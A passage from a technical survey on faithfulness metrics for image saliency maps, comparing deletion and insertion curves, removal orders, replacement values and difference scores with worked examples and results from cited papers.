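| 40% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Lower scores are better, so the first map does better if the tester stops after one step (0.75 against 0.85), but the second does better over all four steps (0.40 against 0.51). The ranking reverses when about 26% of the image has been deleted, so a tester who stops at 15% would choose the first map and one who stops at 30% would choose the second. If deletion continued to 100% with a fixed replacement value, the two curves would meet, because both would end at the same fully replaced picture.

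Integrated Gradients can produce a curve like that of the first map. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek and colleagues compared it with occlusion and LRP on two networks. The output initially fell faster with Integrated Gradients than with the other two methods, then stalled. In one photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, removing 10% of the pixels destroyed most of the class score but left the picture looking almost untouched. They conclude that the method found the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, but not the whole pattern it recognises. Removing those pixels in effect created an adversarial example, an image altered slightly in a way that misleads the network. Occlusion and LRP removed the evidence more steadily.

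Stopping the curve early avoids heavily edited images, but it gives all the weight to the stage where a few sensitive pixels can distort the score most. Deleting patches instead of pixels should reduce this problem, because the saliency map then ranks patches rather than individual pixels.

Poolpol and colleagues read their curves in steps of 5% and computed the area both for the whole image and for the first 30%. Over the whole image, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336. Over the first 30%, Rollout led with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117 (these areas are smaller because they cover less of the curve and aren't divided by its length). Of two weaker methods, Grad-SAM led HiResCAM over the whole image, 0.412 to 0.417, but HiResCAM led over the first 30%, 0.133 to 0.142. The confidence intervals overlap in each case, so the data don't establish a reversal, but they do suggest that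 the ranking of methods with similar scores can depend on where the curve ends.

The right stopping point may depend on what the map is meant to explain. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) stops the curve at 2% of the image. It studies networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, and its curve tracks similarity to one such example instead of a class score. An early stop makes sense there because the relevant part may be as small as a bird's beak.

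Some researchers also report the model's output at single points on the curve. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives the class probability when only the top 10% or 20% of the pixels remain, alongside the areas under the complete curves. A single point has no integration error and is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how the output behaves when a different share of the pixels remains.

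## Removing the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first

A tester can remove a saliency map's highest-scoring pixels first (MoRF) or its lowest-scoring pixels first (LeRF). The two orders test different properties, so a map can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Needed or sufficient

Removing the most relevant patches first (MoRF) tests whether the top-ranked patches are necessary for the network's prediction, because after k steps the image lacks the top k. Removing the least relevant patches first (LeRF) tests whether the top-ranked patches are sufficient, because only the top k remain once all but k have been removed.

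Suppose a network is shown a photograph of two dogs and a leash. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 if at least one dog is visible, and adds 0.2 if the leash is visible. One saliency map ranks both dogs ahead of the leash. Another ranks the leash between the two dogs.

| Ranking | Removal order | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | MoRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 0.52 |
| A, C, B | MoRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0.68 |
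| A, B, C | LeRF | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.62 |
| A, C, B | LeRF | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0.68 |

A lower area under the curve is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF), and a higher area is better when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). The first map therefore scores better under MoRF and the second under LeRF. Neither map is wrong, because the prediction of "dog" disappears only after both dogs are removed, while one dog and the leash are enough to keep it at full strength.

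*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines the two properties formally. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still predicts the original class when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the predicted class. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may have the same effect.

Sufficiency in this sense is a weaker requirement than a high insertion curve. In one photograph, a ResNet50 identified a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. Kelly and Chockler found a very small sufficient set of pixels, but the confidence was only 0.04 when just those pixels were visible. "Washbasin" was still the top class, but an insertion curve would barely have risen because it records the probability. A larger set that was both sufficient and necessary gave a confidence of 0.757, which was higher than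 for the whole photograph.

### Insertion as LeRF deletion in reverse

With the same replacement value, insertion in the usual order, highest score first, gives the same area as LeRF deletion. Suppose the image has n patches. After k steps, insertion has restored the top k patches, and the other n − k still hold the replacement. After n − k steps, LeRF deletion has replaced the bottom n − k patches and left the top k intact. These are the same picture, so

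insertion reading k = LeRF deletion reading n − k

The LeRF deletion curve and the insertion curve contain the same readings in opposite order, so the trapezoid rule gives them the same area. In the example, the first map's LeRF readings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0 become insertion readings of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. By the same argument, inserting the least relevant patches first is equivalent to MoRF deletion. Wang and Wang prove both equivalences in their 2024 paper.

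The proof requires that the replacement values depend only on which patches are missing. With random noise, the areas under the curves match only on average. Both curves must also run to the end. If both tests stop after 15% of the patches, insertion has tested only images that are at least 85% replaced, while LeRF deletion has tested only images that are at least 85% intact.

The original pair of tests in RISE doesn't meet the first condition, because Petsiuk and colleagues used gray for deletion and blur for insertion. Their insertion score is equivalent to LeRF deletion with blur, so the two scores differ in both removal order and replacement value. If a map does well on one score and badly on the other, a tester can't tell whether the order or the replacement value is responsible.

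*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives an extreme example of how the reference image can make the tests disagree. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that a classification depends on many pixels. A deletion test that moves towards an adversarial image, which differs from the original in only a few pixels, will show that changing those few is enough to change the classification. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things.

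The names also cause confusion. Blücher and colleagues call the two orders "most influential first" and "least influential first". In the text, they define a high area under the curve as good for the first and a low area as good for the second, which is backwards, although their diagram is correct.

### When both orders have the same best ranking

In a linear model, the same ranking is best for deletion and insertion. Hama and colleagues extend this to additive models, whose output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature. These functions can be nonlinear, but replacing a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. The best ranking for both tests therefore still starts with the features whose replacement lowers the output most.

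The best ranking is also the same for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, which converts a sum into a probability. Sorting pixels by how much removing each one lowers the output gives the lowest possible output at every deletion step. An increasing function can't change which of two outputs is lower, though it may change the areas under the curves.

Image classifiers rarely meet this condition. The logits of a deep network aren't additive, because the effect of removing one patch depends on which others have already been removed. Even if they were additive, the softmax probability of one class among many would depend on several logits that change together.

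### How interaction separates the two orders

Hama and colleagues derive a formula that shows where these interactions enter the score. For a deletion curve with n features,

sum of readings = (n + 1) × h₀ + Σ (n + 1 − last(u)) × Δᵤ

The sum runs over every group u of one or more features, and last(u) is the position of the group's last member in the removal order. For a single feature, Δᵤ is the change in output when only that feature is removed. For a pair, it is the change when both are removed, minus the changes from removing each one alone. An interaction therefore affects the curve only once the last member of the group has been removed.

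In the photograph of two dogs, removing either dog (A or B) alone does not change the output, but removing both lowers it by 0.7, so the pair has an interaction of −0.7. Removing the leash (C) lowers the output by a further 0.2, whether or not the dogs have been removed. The four outputs, from the intact image to the removal of all three, sum to 4 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 for the order A, B, C and 4 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.7 = 2.5 for A, C, B. The first order scores better under MoRF, where a lower sum is better, because it removes both dogs sooner.

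For insertion, the same formula starts from the fully replaced picture. Either dog alone raises the output by 0.7, but the second adds nothing once the first is there, so the interaction is again −0.7. Because a high area is now good, this redundancy favors completing the pair as late as possible, whereas in deletion it favors completing the pair as early as possible.

Shapley values don't resolve this conflict, because they average a feature's effect over all orders, while a curve uses only one. They split the interaction equally between the dogs, so each dog gets 0.35 and the leash gets 0.20. That ranking puts both dogs first, which is best for MoRF but not for LeRF. Hama and colleagues construct a similar three-feature case in which sorting by Shapley value doesn't give the best insertion area.

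MoRF gives a better score to a map that ranks all the relevant features first when those features are redundant, whereas LeRF does so when they work only together. Suppose a network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise, and the third patch is sky. Removing either wheel destroys the prediction, so MoRF gives the same area, 0.15, to a map that ranks both wheels first and to one that ranks the sky between them. LeRF separates the maps, giving 0.45 to the first and 0.15 to the second.

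In real networks, restoring parts of an image can also lower the score of the correct class. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels from a photograph that was enough for a ResNet50 to predict "ladybug", as it did for the whole photograph. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt.

MoRF and LeRF can disagree even when the test has no fault. Rong and colleagues judged ROAD partly by how closely the two orders agreed. Better agreement may mean that their pixel replacement removed an artefact, but even a perfect replacement wouldn't make the orders agree on every network.

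### Tomsett's reliability tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence that the two orders disagree in practice. They trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared gradient saliency, gradient times input, a version of SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores) and an edge detector, which ignores the network.

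They removed single pixels, up to 100 of the 1,024 in each image, and replaced them with the dataset mean or random colours. They used the area over the curve as the score, so higher is better for MoRF and lower is better for LeRF.

Under MoRF, gradient times input came first when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. Under LeRF, the edge detector, which does not use the network, and deep Taylor decomposition came first with both replacements, ahead of SHAP in third place and gradient times input in last.

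Tomsett and colleagues explain this by noting that the pixels an edge detector ranks lowest mostly lie in large areas of even colour. Setting them to the mean removes little that helps the network recognise the object. The early stopping point probably helped too. After 100 pixels are removed, about 90% of the image remains, so a map can do well by finding a tenth of the image that doesn't matter. This version of LeRF therefore hardly tests whether a map's top pixels are enough for the network to recognise the object.

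They also borrowed reliability measures from psychological testing. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the images agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. After 100 removals, all the values were lower than that:

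| Order and methods | α, mean colour | α, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, with edge detector | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| MoRF, without edge detector | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, with edge detector | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LeRF, without edge detector | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The averages in this experiment, taken over 10,000 images, had very narrow confidence intervals. But the method with the best average may not give the best map for a particular image, so the ranking is little help in deciding whether to trust a single explanation.

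Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether the two orders measure the same thing. For each method, they replaced removed pixels with the mean colour and computed the Spearman correlation between its MoRF and LeRF scores across images. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They took this variation as a sign that the metrics don't measure one underlying quality.

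The result may be worse than that, because a high score is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing either one. If they didn't, a positive correlation means that a map tends to do well under MoRF on the same images where it does badly under LeRF. The likely reason is that the network easily stops recognizing some images, whichever pixels the tester removes. Frog pictures fit this explanation, since their maps generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than maps for other classes.

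Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network, removing single pixels, and present the result as an illustration of what can go wrong, not a general result. Blücher and colleagues later saw similar reversals on ImageNet. With patches from training images as the replacement, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods under MoRF and last under LeRF. With diffusion inpainting, it ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF. So neither order consistently favours Integrated Gradients, and the effect of changing the order depends on the replacement value.

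### Why insertion rankings may look stable

Picard and colleagues connect the steadier insertion rankings on their ResNet-50 with the finding that about 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images close to it. They don't treat the steadier rankings as a point in favour of insertion.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion starts with an image too unlike the training images for the network to process reliably, so the highest-scoring maps are those that make the image resemble the training images in the fewest steps. The same maps may do this whatever the replacement value, which would keep the ranking stable without making it faithful. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly measures how the network responds to images unlike its training images, while deletion could be reliable with a suitable replacement.

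The 80% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some of the contrast comes from the shapes of good deletion and insertion curves. With the same replacement value, both curves cover every level of replacement from 0 to 100%, but the output is high at different levels. Suppose a good deletion curve falls in a straight line to zero over the first 10% of the image. All of its area then comes from pictures that are at least 90% intact. If a good insertion curve rises to its full height over the first 10% and stays there, 47% of its area comes from pictures with more than half of the image missing.

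The share of the area also doesn't show which parts of the curves determine the ranking. For example, the first score on a deletion curve adds to every map's area, but it is the same for every map because no pixels have been removed yet. To learn how much unfamiliar images affect the ranking, a tester would have to measure where the maps' curves differ.

This stability isn't universal. Insertion rankings were less stable on the vision transformer that Picard and colleagues tested, and across Blücher and colleagues' 40 settings, LeRF produced 23 distinct rankings while MoRF produced 17.

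### The case for LeRF

Wang and Wang instead prefer LeRF. A map gets a good MoRF score if removing a few pixels makes the network's output drop sharply, but the output can also drop because the removal corrupts the image. A map can therefore score well under MoRF by ranking such pixels highest, even if they hold no evidence for the class. Under LeRF, this corruption lowers the map's score.

Wang and Wang tested this with TRACE, their search for the best possible removal order. They optimised one order for MoRF and another for LeRF, then scored each on the other test. The order optimised for MoRF did very badly under LeRF, because the output fell quickly when they removed its supposedly unimportant patches first. The order optimised for LeRF did much better under MoRF, where removing its top patches first made the output fall quickly. They conclude that LeRF is a much better choice if a tester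 uses only one of the two tests.

This asymmetry can also arise without distribution shift, as it does in the bicycle example. Ranking wheel, sky, wheel is optimal for MoRF but poor for LeRF, while ranking both wheels first is optimal for both. A network that needs several parts of an object together could therefore produce Wang and Wang's result even if every edited image looked natural. Their better evidence for distribution shift is that the order optimised for MoRF became noisier as the patches shrank.

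LeRF also has weaknesses. TRACE could raise the output well above its starting value by removing the right patches, so a high LeRF area can reflect more than the preservation of evidence. In a photograph of a sea snake, the search kept a small bump on the ground until nearly the end. Wang and Wang suspect that the network mistook the bump for part of a snake. Discovering such a mistake would be useful, but keeping the mistaken feature can raise a LeRF score just as keeping the snake does.

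Picard and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the images that contribute most of a curve's area are, while Wang and Wang consider whether unfamiliar images raise or lower the score. Distribution shift usually lowers the output for the original class, which improves a map's result under MoRF and worsens it under LeRF. Insertion can therefore depend heavily on unfamiliar images, as Picard and colleagues find, even though a map gains nothing by making them more unfamiliar.

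LeRF is also biased. It favours maps whose lowest-ranked pixels can be removed with little effect on the network's output, and on many networks this is true of large flat areas. LeRF can therefore overrate an edge detector, which ranks those areas lowest, just as MoRF can overrate a map that finds fragile pixels.

### Signed and absolute scores

Both orders also depend on whether the tester ranks pixels by signed or absolute score. Signed LeRF starts with the pixels scored most negative, so it first tests whether those pixels are evidence against the class, while absolute LeRF starts with the pixels scored nearest zero and first tests whether they are irrelevant to it.

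In an additive model, ranking features by signed relevance is better than ranking them by absolute relevance for both removal orders. Suppose a logit starts at 1.0 and removing three features changes it by −0.5, −0.1 and +0.4. For MoRF, where lower is better, the signed ranking gives logits of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, while the absolute ranking gives 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. For LeRF, where higher is better, the signed ranking gives 1.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.8, while the absolute ranking gives 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8.

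The advantage under LeRF can disappear when the curve plots probabilities. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the network classified 59% of the test images with a probability above 0.99, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise the output. Gradient times input and SHAP, the two methods with negative scores, did worse than random removal under LeRF, but they did better than random among the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

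In tests on a ResNet-50 with 25 patches and OpenCV inpainting, Blücher and colleagues found that taking absolute values raised the difference score of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, but that of Integrated Gradients only from 0.23 to 0.24. One likely reason is that raw gradients with opposite signs cancel within a patch. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path first, which may make its signs more reliable.

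Taking absolute values can matter more for Integrated Gradients, as it did in another test that used diffusion inpainting and MoRF alone. There, it raised the method's lead over random removal from 0.10 to 0.14. Gradient saliency, which already used absolute values, scored 0.15, so most of its apparent advantage over Integrated Gradients in that test came from using absolute values.

The ranking also depends on when the tester takes absolute values. Kakati and Puhan add up the colour channels first, so a pixel with +0.5 in red and −0.5 in blue scores zero and is among the first removed under LeRF. Taking absolute values before adding would give the same pixel a score of 1 and could move it to the other end of the ranking.

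## Subtracting one removal order from the other

The removal order and the replacement value can't be judged separately, because changing one can undo the effect of changing the other. Blücher and colleagues show this with three methods:

| Rank | Training patches, MoRF | Training patches, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
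| 2 | LRP | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient saliency |

Switching from training patches to diffusion inpainting swaps the two rankings. LRP beats gradient saliency in all four columns, but the other two pairs of methods change order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Two random rankings of three methods would have a tau this low or lower half the time.

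Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to run both orders with the same replacement value and subtract one area from the other.

### Seventeen rankings and twenty-three

They first measured the disagreement on a larger scale, with 100 random ImageNet images and 40 settings. The settings combined four numbers of patches per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five replacement values (the dataset mean, training patches, a colour from the image, OpenCV inpainting and diffusion inpainting) and two ResNet-50s (the standard one and the more heavily trained timm version). In each setting they ranked gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, a noise-averaged version of each, gradient times input, LRP and a random order.

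MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF produced 23. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone wanting to promote a method could pick the setting in which it did best.

The rankings were more consistent than these counts suggest. The same ranking was most common under both removal orders, and how closely a setting reproduced it depended on the random-order area, R, which is measured without a saliency map. At high R, the MoRF rankings agreed fully. The LeRF rankings were most consistent at medium R, although their top positions also agreed at low R. At the lowest values of R, the random order beat established methods under both MoRF and LeRF, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign that the network's output was unreliable there.

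To quantify the pattern, the researchers scored each ranking by its agreement with the most common one, giving more weight to the top places. This agreement correlated with R at 0.79 for MoRF and 0.45 for LeRF, while sorting the settings at random typically gave correlations within 0.16 of zero. R is therefore a useful guide to which settings will agree with each other. It is weaker evidence about which settings are right, because the most common ranking depends on which 40 settings the researchers chose.

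### How much room a random order leaves

Blücher and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how far a saliency map can improve on a random order. If the curve plots probabilities, every area lies between 0 and 1. Under MoRF a good map has a low area, so its gain over the random order is

MoRF gain = R − MoRF area, which is at most R

Under LeRF a good map has a high area, so

LeRF gain = LeRF area − R, which is at most 1 − R

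When R is 0.2, a map can gain at most 0.2 under MoRF but up to 0.8 under LeRF. When R is 0.8, the limits swap. Suppose one map achieves 50% of the possible gain under both orders, and another achieves 40%:

| R | Gains under MoRF | Gap | Gains under LeRF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 and 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 and 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.10 and 0.08 | 0.02 |

As R increases, MoRF gets better at separating these maps and LeRF gets worse. If chance errors in the areas are around 0.03, MoRF can't reliably separate the maps at R = 0.2, and LeRF can't at R = 0.8.

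The measured curves fit this account. For each setting, Blücher and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the curves of every pair of methods. This spread correlated strongly with R, at 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF. However, a wide spread only helps if the differences reflect faithfulness and not, say, a bias towards speckled maps.

The limits are also only upper bounds, which may not be reachable. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 as long as any one of ten patches is visible. Every removal order then gives the same curve, which stays at 0.9 until the last patch is removed, so R is 0.855. The limit for MoRF suggests that a large gain is possible, but no map can gain anything.

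This argument could explain the three-method table. Training patches make the output fall steeply, so R is low and LeRF has more room. Diffusion inpainting keeps the output high, so MoRF has more room. LeRF with training patches and MoRF with diffusion inpainting produce the same ranking, with LRP first and Integrated Gradients last. But the two combinations with little room also produce the same ranking as each other, with Integrated Gradients first. If low resolution had put the methods in random order, these two rankings would match only one time in six. The match could still be luck, or something systematic may favour Integrated Gradients when there is little room.

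### R cancels

The difference score adds the two gains:

difference score = (R − MoRF area) + (LeRF area − R) = LeRF area − MoRF area

Blücher and colleagues call this difference symmetric relevance gain. A random order scores zero on average, because reversing it gives another random order. The theoretical maximum is 1 for any R. In the example above, the better map scores 0.50 and the other 0.40 at both values of R, so the gap stays at 0.10.

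Subtracting R from a single area would not change any ranking, since R is the same for every method in a given setting. Only combining the two orders can change the rankings. Across the same 40 settings, the difference score produced 7 different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements were between methods with neighbouring ranks or among low-ranked methods. Blücher and colleagues say in their abstract that the score resolves the disagreement. That slightly overstates the result, since seven rankings remain, but the improvement is large.

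They also report the variance of LRP's results across the settings, which was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain, 0.0128 for the LeRF gain and 0.0005 for the difference score. They describe the difference score as up to ten times more stable, but the variances differ by a factor of more than 20 and the standard deviations by a factor of about five.

These three figures also show why the score is steady. If the two gains had varied independently, the variance of their sum would be 0.0110 + 0.0128 = 0.0238. It is only 0.0005, so the correlation between the gains must be about −0.98. When a change of setting lowered LRP's gain under one order, it raised the gain under the other by almost the same amount. Averaging out chance errors could not produce such a small variance, so for LRP, at least, the mechanism is the one Blücher and colleagues describe.

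The standard deviation of LRP's difference score is about 0.022. In the benchmark with 25 patches and OpenCV inpainting, LRP led gradient saliency by 0.10, while gradient saliency led Integrated Gradients by only 0.02. If the other methods vary about as much as LRP, a change of setting could easily reverse gradient saliency's lead over Integrated Gradients, but not LRP's lead over gradient saliency.

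The difference score can save computation because it works with faster replacements, though it needs two curves instead of one. A MoRF test has the most room with a replacement value that keeps R high, and the best of those, diffusion inpainting, is slow. Blücher and colleagues compared the difference score, using OpenCV inpainting, with the MoRF gain, using diffusion inpainting. Both ranked LRP and six variants of the gradient methods in the same order.

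The two tests' rankings were less consistent for methods that replace patches. PredDiff removes one patch from the intact image, while ArchAttribute restores one patch to a fully replaced image. PredDiff beat ArchAttribute on the difference score, 0.33 to 0.25, but trailed it on the diffusion test, 0.18 to 0.19. Part of this change may come from the maps, because both methods computed them with OpenCV inpainting for the first test and with training patches for the second.

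### Earlier versions of the score

The difference score predates its current name. In the appendix to their 2015 paper on region perturbation, Samek and colleagues defined LeRF and the "area between perturbation curves", which is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF readings. When the curves are complete and the replacement value is fixed, the first and last gaps are zero, so this average ranks methods in the same order as the difference between trapezoid areas.

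Samek and colleagues used the gap to compare replacement values rather than attribution methods. With LRP's maps fixed, they tried four replacements on photographs of scenes: uniform random colours, random colours that match the statistics of real images, the average colour at each position, and a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The gap was small with blur and average colours, because the network could still classify the images after losing many relevant regions. It was much larger with the two kinds of random colour. They took a large gap as a sign of a good replacement, one that removes information without adding misleading structure.

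This use conflicts with the later one, because the score must depend on the replacement value to help a tester choose one, but must barely depend on it to free the ranking of methods from that choice. The two experiments also measured different outputs. Samek and colleagues recorded the output of the last linear layer, which has no fixed limits, so the ceilings of R and 1 − R don't apply to their curves.

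Blücher and colleagues credit this appendix but say that later work did not take up the area between the curves, although *Restricting the Flow* had already used it in 2020 to rank attribution methods on the full ImageNet validation set. That paper added LeRF because a map can score well on MoRF alone by ranking highly the tiles whose removal merely disrupts the network.

In the paper's results, the top-scoring method still depended on tile size after subtraction, though the gaps were tiny. On a ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the best score for the paper's own method, IBA, was 0.573, ahead of 0.565 for Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM led by 0.577 to 0.573. IBA's scores also call for caution because the researchers had tuned its settings to maximise this same measure.

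The second warning is that a high difference score may not mean that a map is faithful. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, scored 0.491 with the smaller tiles, well above the 0.401 of Integrated Gradients. Yet its maps stayed similar when the researchers replaced a large part of the network's weights with random numbers, and they conclude that it does not explain predictions faithfully.

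### Insertion minus deletion

Recent papers often report insertion minus deletion instead. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a method that learns to rank image regions, uses this difference to measure faithfulness. It also reports a second version, the gap between the two removal orders when the curve tracks the network's accuracy.

Insertion minus deletion equals the difference score only if both curves use the same replacement value. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow RISE in using zero for deletion and blur for insertion. R then has two values, and they don't cancel:

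insertion area − deletion area = LeRF gain with blur + MoRF gain with zero + (R with blur − R with zero)

If R is 0.5 with blur and 0.2 with zero, a random map scores 0.3. Every method's score includes this same 0.3, so it doesn't affect the ranking on one network, but a positive score no longer means that a map beats a random one.

The result also depends on which features are removed first. Møller and colleagues define the deletion curve as one minus the output when the least relevant features are removed first. They show that, with a shared replacement value, the deletion area then equals one minus the insertion area. Subtracting this deletion area from the insertion area gives twice the insertion area, minus one, which ranks methods the same way as the insertion area alone. A tester who wants information from both orders has to subtract the area for removing the most relevant features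 first (MoRF).

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies the score to text instead of images, but removes at most 20% of the words. Suppose random removal leaves the output at 0.9 of its starting value on average over that range. Unless removing words raises the output above its starting value, a map can gain up to 0.9 under MoRF but at most 0.1 under LeRF, so the result would be close to a MoRF score.

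### Picard's counter-evidence

Picard and colleagues tested the difference score with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values, using their 14,000 saliency maps for a ResNet-50. The ranking still depended on the replacement value. They describe the score as no more stable than deletion or insertion, and attribute Blücher and colleagues' better result to replacement values that remove too little information.

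This test covers more methods and replacement values than the original, and its result is a serious problem for the claim that the score works with any replacement. But Picard and colleagues show the rankings only as a plot, without counting them or measuring their agreement, so readers can't compare the result directly with the drop from 17 or 23 rankings to seven. With twice as many methods, far more pairs could also swap places. Picard and colleagues also define the areas using logits, so R still cancels, but the ceilings that motivate the score disappear.

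Their explanation may be incomplete. Blücher and colleagues did include one replacement, training patches, that makes the output for the original class fall steeply. But these patches add evidence for other classes, so they may not count as strong removal on Picard and colleagues' measure, which is based on a fall in the logits.

Another possible reason is that subtraction makes a ranking more stable only when the two orders have errors in opposite directions, as they did for LRP. On Picard and colleagues' ResNet-50, insertion was more stable than deletion. An insertion score that doesn't change can't offset changes in the deletion score, so the difference will change too.

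### What subtraction leaves in place

R disappears from the formula, but it still affects how much each order counts. Suppose a map achieves a share u of the possible gain under MoRF and a share v under LeRF. Then

difference score = u × R + v × (1 − R)

The score is independent of R only if u and v are equal. LRP's steady results suggest that it does about equally well under both orders. For maps that do better under one order than the other, the ranking can reverse:

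| Map | Score at R = 0.2 | Score at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.6, v = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| u = 0.2, v = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

At low R, the score therefore depends mostly on LeRF, but Blücher and colleagues consider the network's output least reliable in those settings. They acknowledge that when LeRF is used alone, the settings that separate methods best are the least trustworthy. Adding the MoRF gain doesn't solve this problem, because that gain is small at low R.

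Subtraction also can't correct a replacement value that favours the wrong map. In a linear model, the MoRF and LeRF areas of any map add up to the same constant, f(x) + f(b), where b is the replacement. The difference score is therefore that constant minus twice the MoRF area, and it ranks maps exactly as MoRF does alone. In the earlier example with two features, changing the replacement value from 0 to −2 reversed the ranking. Using sums of readings, the difference scores are as follows:

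| Replacement value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3 | 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 |
| −2 | −7.9 + 11.6 = 3.7 | −11.6 + 7.9 = −3.7 |

The reversal remains, and the gap between the maps has doubled. Blücher and colleagues support combining the two removal orders by citing the result that both have the same best ranking in additive models, but combining them adds no information in those models.

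An artefact can survive the subtraction in the same way. If graying out one patch lowers the output only because the gray looks odd there, a map that ranks that patch first scores better under both orders. The output drops early under MoRF and late under LeRF, and the difference score adds the two undeserved gains.

The score also does not remove the advantage of a method that uses the same replacement value as the test. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the average gap between the two curves for explanations computed with the test's replacement, so it limits its claim of faithfulness to that replacement.

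Finally, the difference score can be zero even when the two orders disagree about a map's quality. In the photograph of two dogs and a leash, the map that ranks the leash between the dogs has an area of 0.68 under both orders, so its difference score is zero, the same as for a random map. But 0.68 is the best possible LeRF area for that picture. The random-order area is about 0.61, so the map is nearly 0.08 better than random under LeRF and worse by the same amount under MoRF.

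### Whether insertion or deletion is steadier

Picard and colleagues' steadier insertion rankings seem to conflict with Blücher and colleagues' counts, in which LeRF, the equivalent of insertion, produced 23 different rankings and MoRF produced 17. Part of the conflict may come from the counting. A swap between two nearly tied methods adds a new ranking just as a complete reversal does, so the difference between the counts is not large. Blücher and colleagues also varied the network and the number of patches, whereas Picard and colleagues compared replacement values on one network at a time.

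The replacement values could explain more of it. Sixteen of Blücher and colleagues' 40 settings use inpainting, which generally keeps R high and leaves LeRF little room. Picard and colleagues used no inpainting. If their replacement values gave a low R on the ResNet-50, insertion had more room than deletion and should have ranked the methods more consistently.

This account only partly explains Picard and colleagues' results for a vision transformer. Transformers tolerate covered patches better than ResNets do, so R was probably higher and left less room for insertion, which would explain why insertion's rankings became less steady. But a higher R should also have made deletion's rankings steadier, and Picard and colleagues found them as unreliable as before.

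Picard and colleagues' own explanation, that the starting image is strange, is hard to separate from the argument about room because strange images also tend to lower R. A familiar starting image with a low R would help separate them, and Blücher and colleagues' training patches come close to providing one. With these patches, a fully replaced image is another photograph, and the LeRF results still reflected the most common ranking of the methods. This favours the argument about room, although the half-replaced images were collages of two scenes and may have looked strange to the network for a different reason.

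## Output scale and normalization of the area

The argument about how much room a random order leaves depends on the curve plotting probabilities, but some testers plot logits or accuracy. This choice affects what counts as evidence in a deletion test. Testers often rescale the area afterwards, which can change the ranking again.

### Probability, logit and accuracy

Softmax compares the logits of all classes. With two classes, it turns the logits z₁ and z₂ into a probability for class 1 of

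p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

so only the gap between the logits matters. Suppose a network gives a picture a logit of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which makes the probability of "dog" 0.73. The tester then deletes a patch that supports only "cat", and the cat logit falls to −1. The dog logit is still 2, but the probability of "dog" rises to 0.95. On a logit curve the patch looks irrelevant, while on a probability curve it counts as evidence against "dog".

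The opposite happens with evidence that two classes share. In another picture, a snout adds 3 to the dog logit, a patch of fur adds 4 to both the dog and cat logits, and a cat's ear adds 1 to the cat logit. The table shows the outputs as the three patches are removed.

| Deletion order | Dog logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
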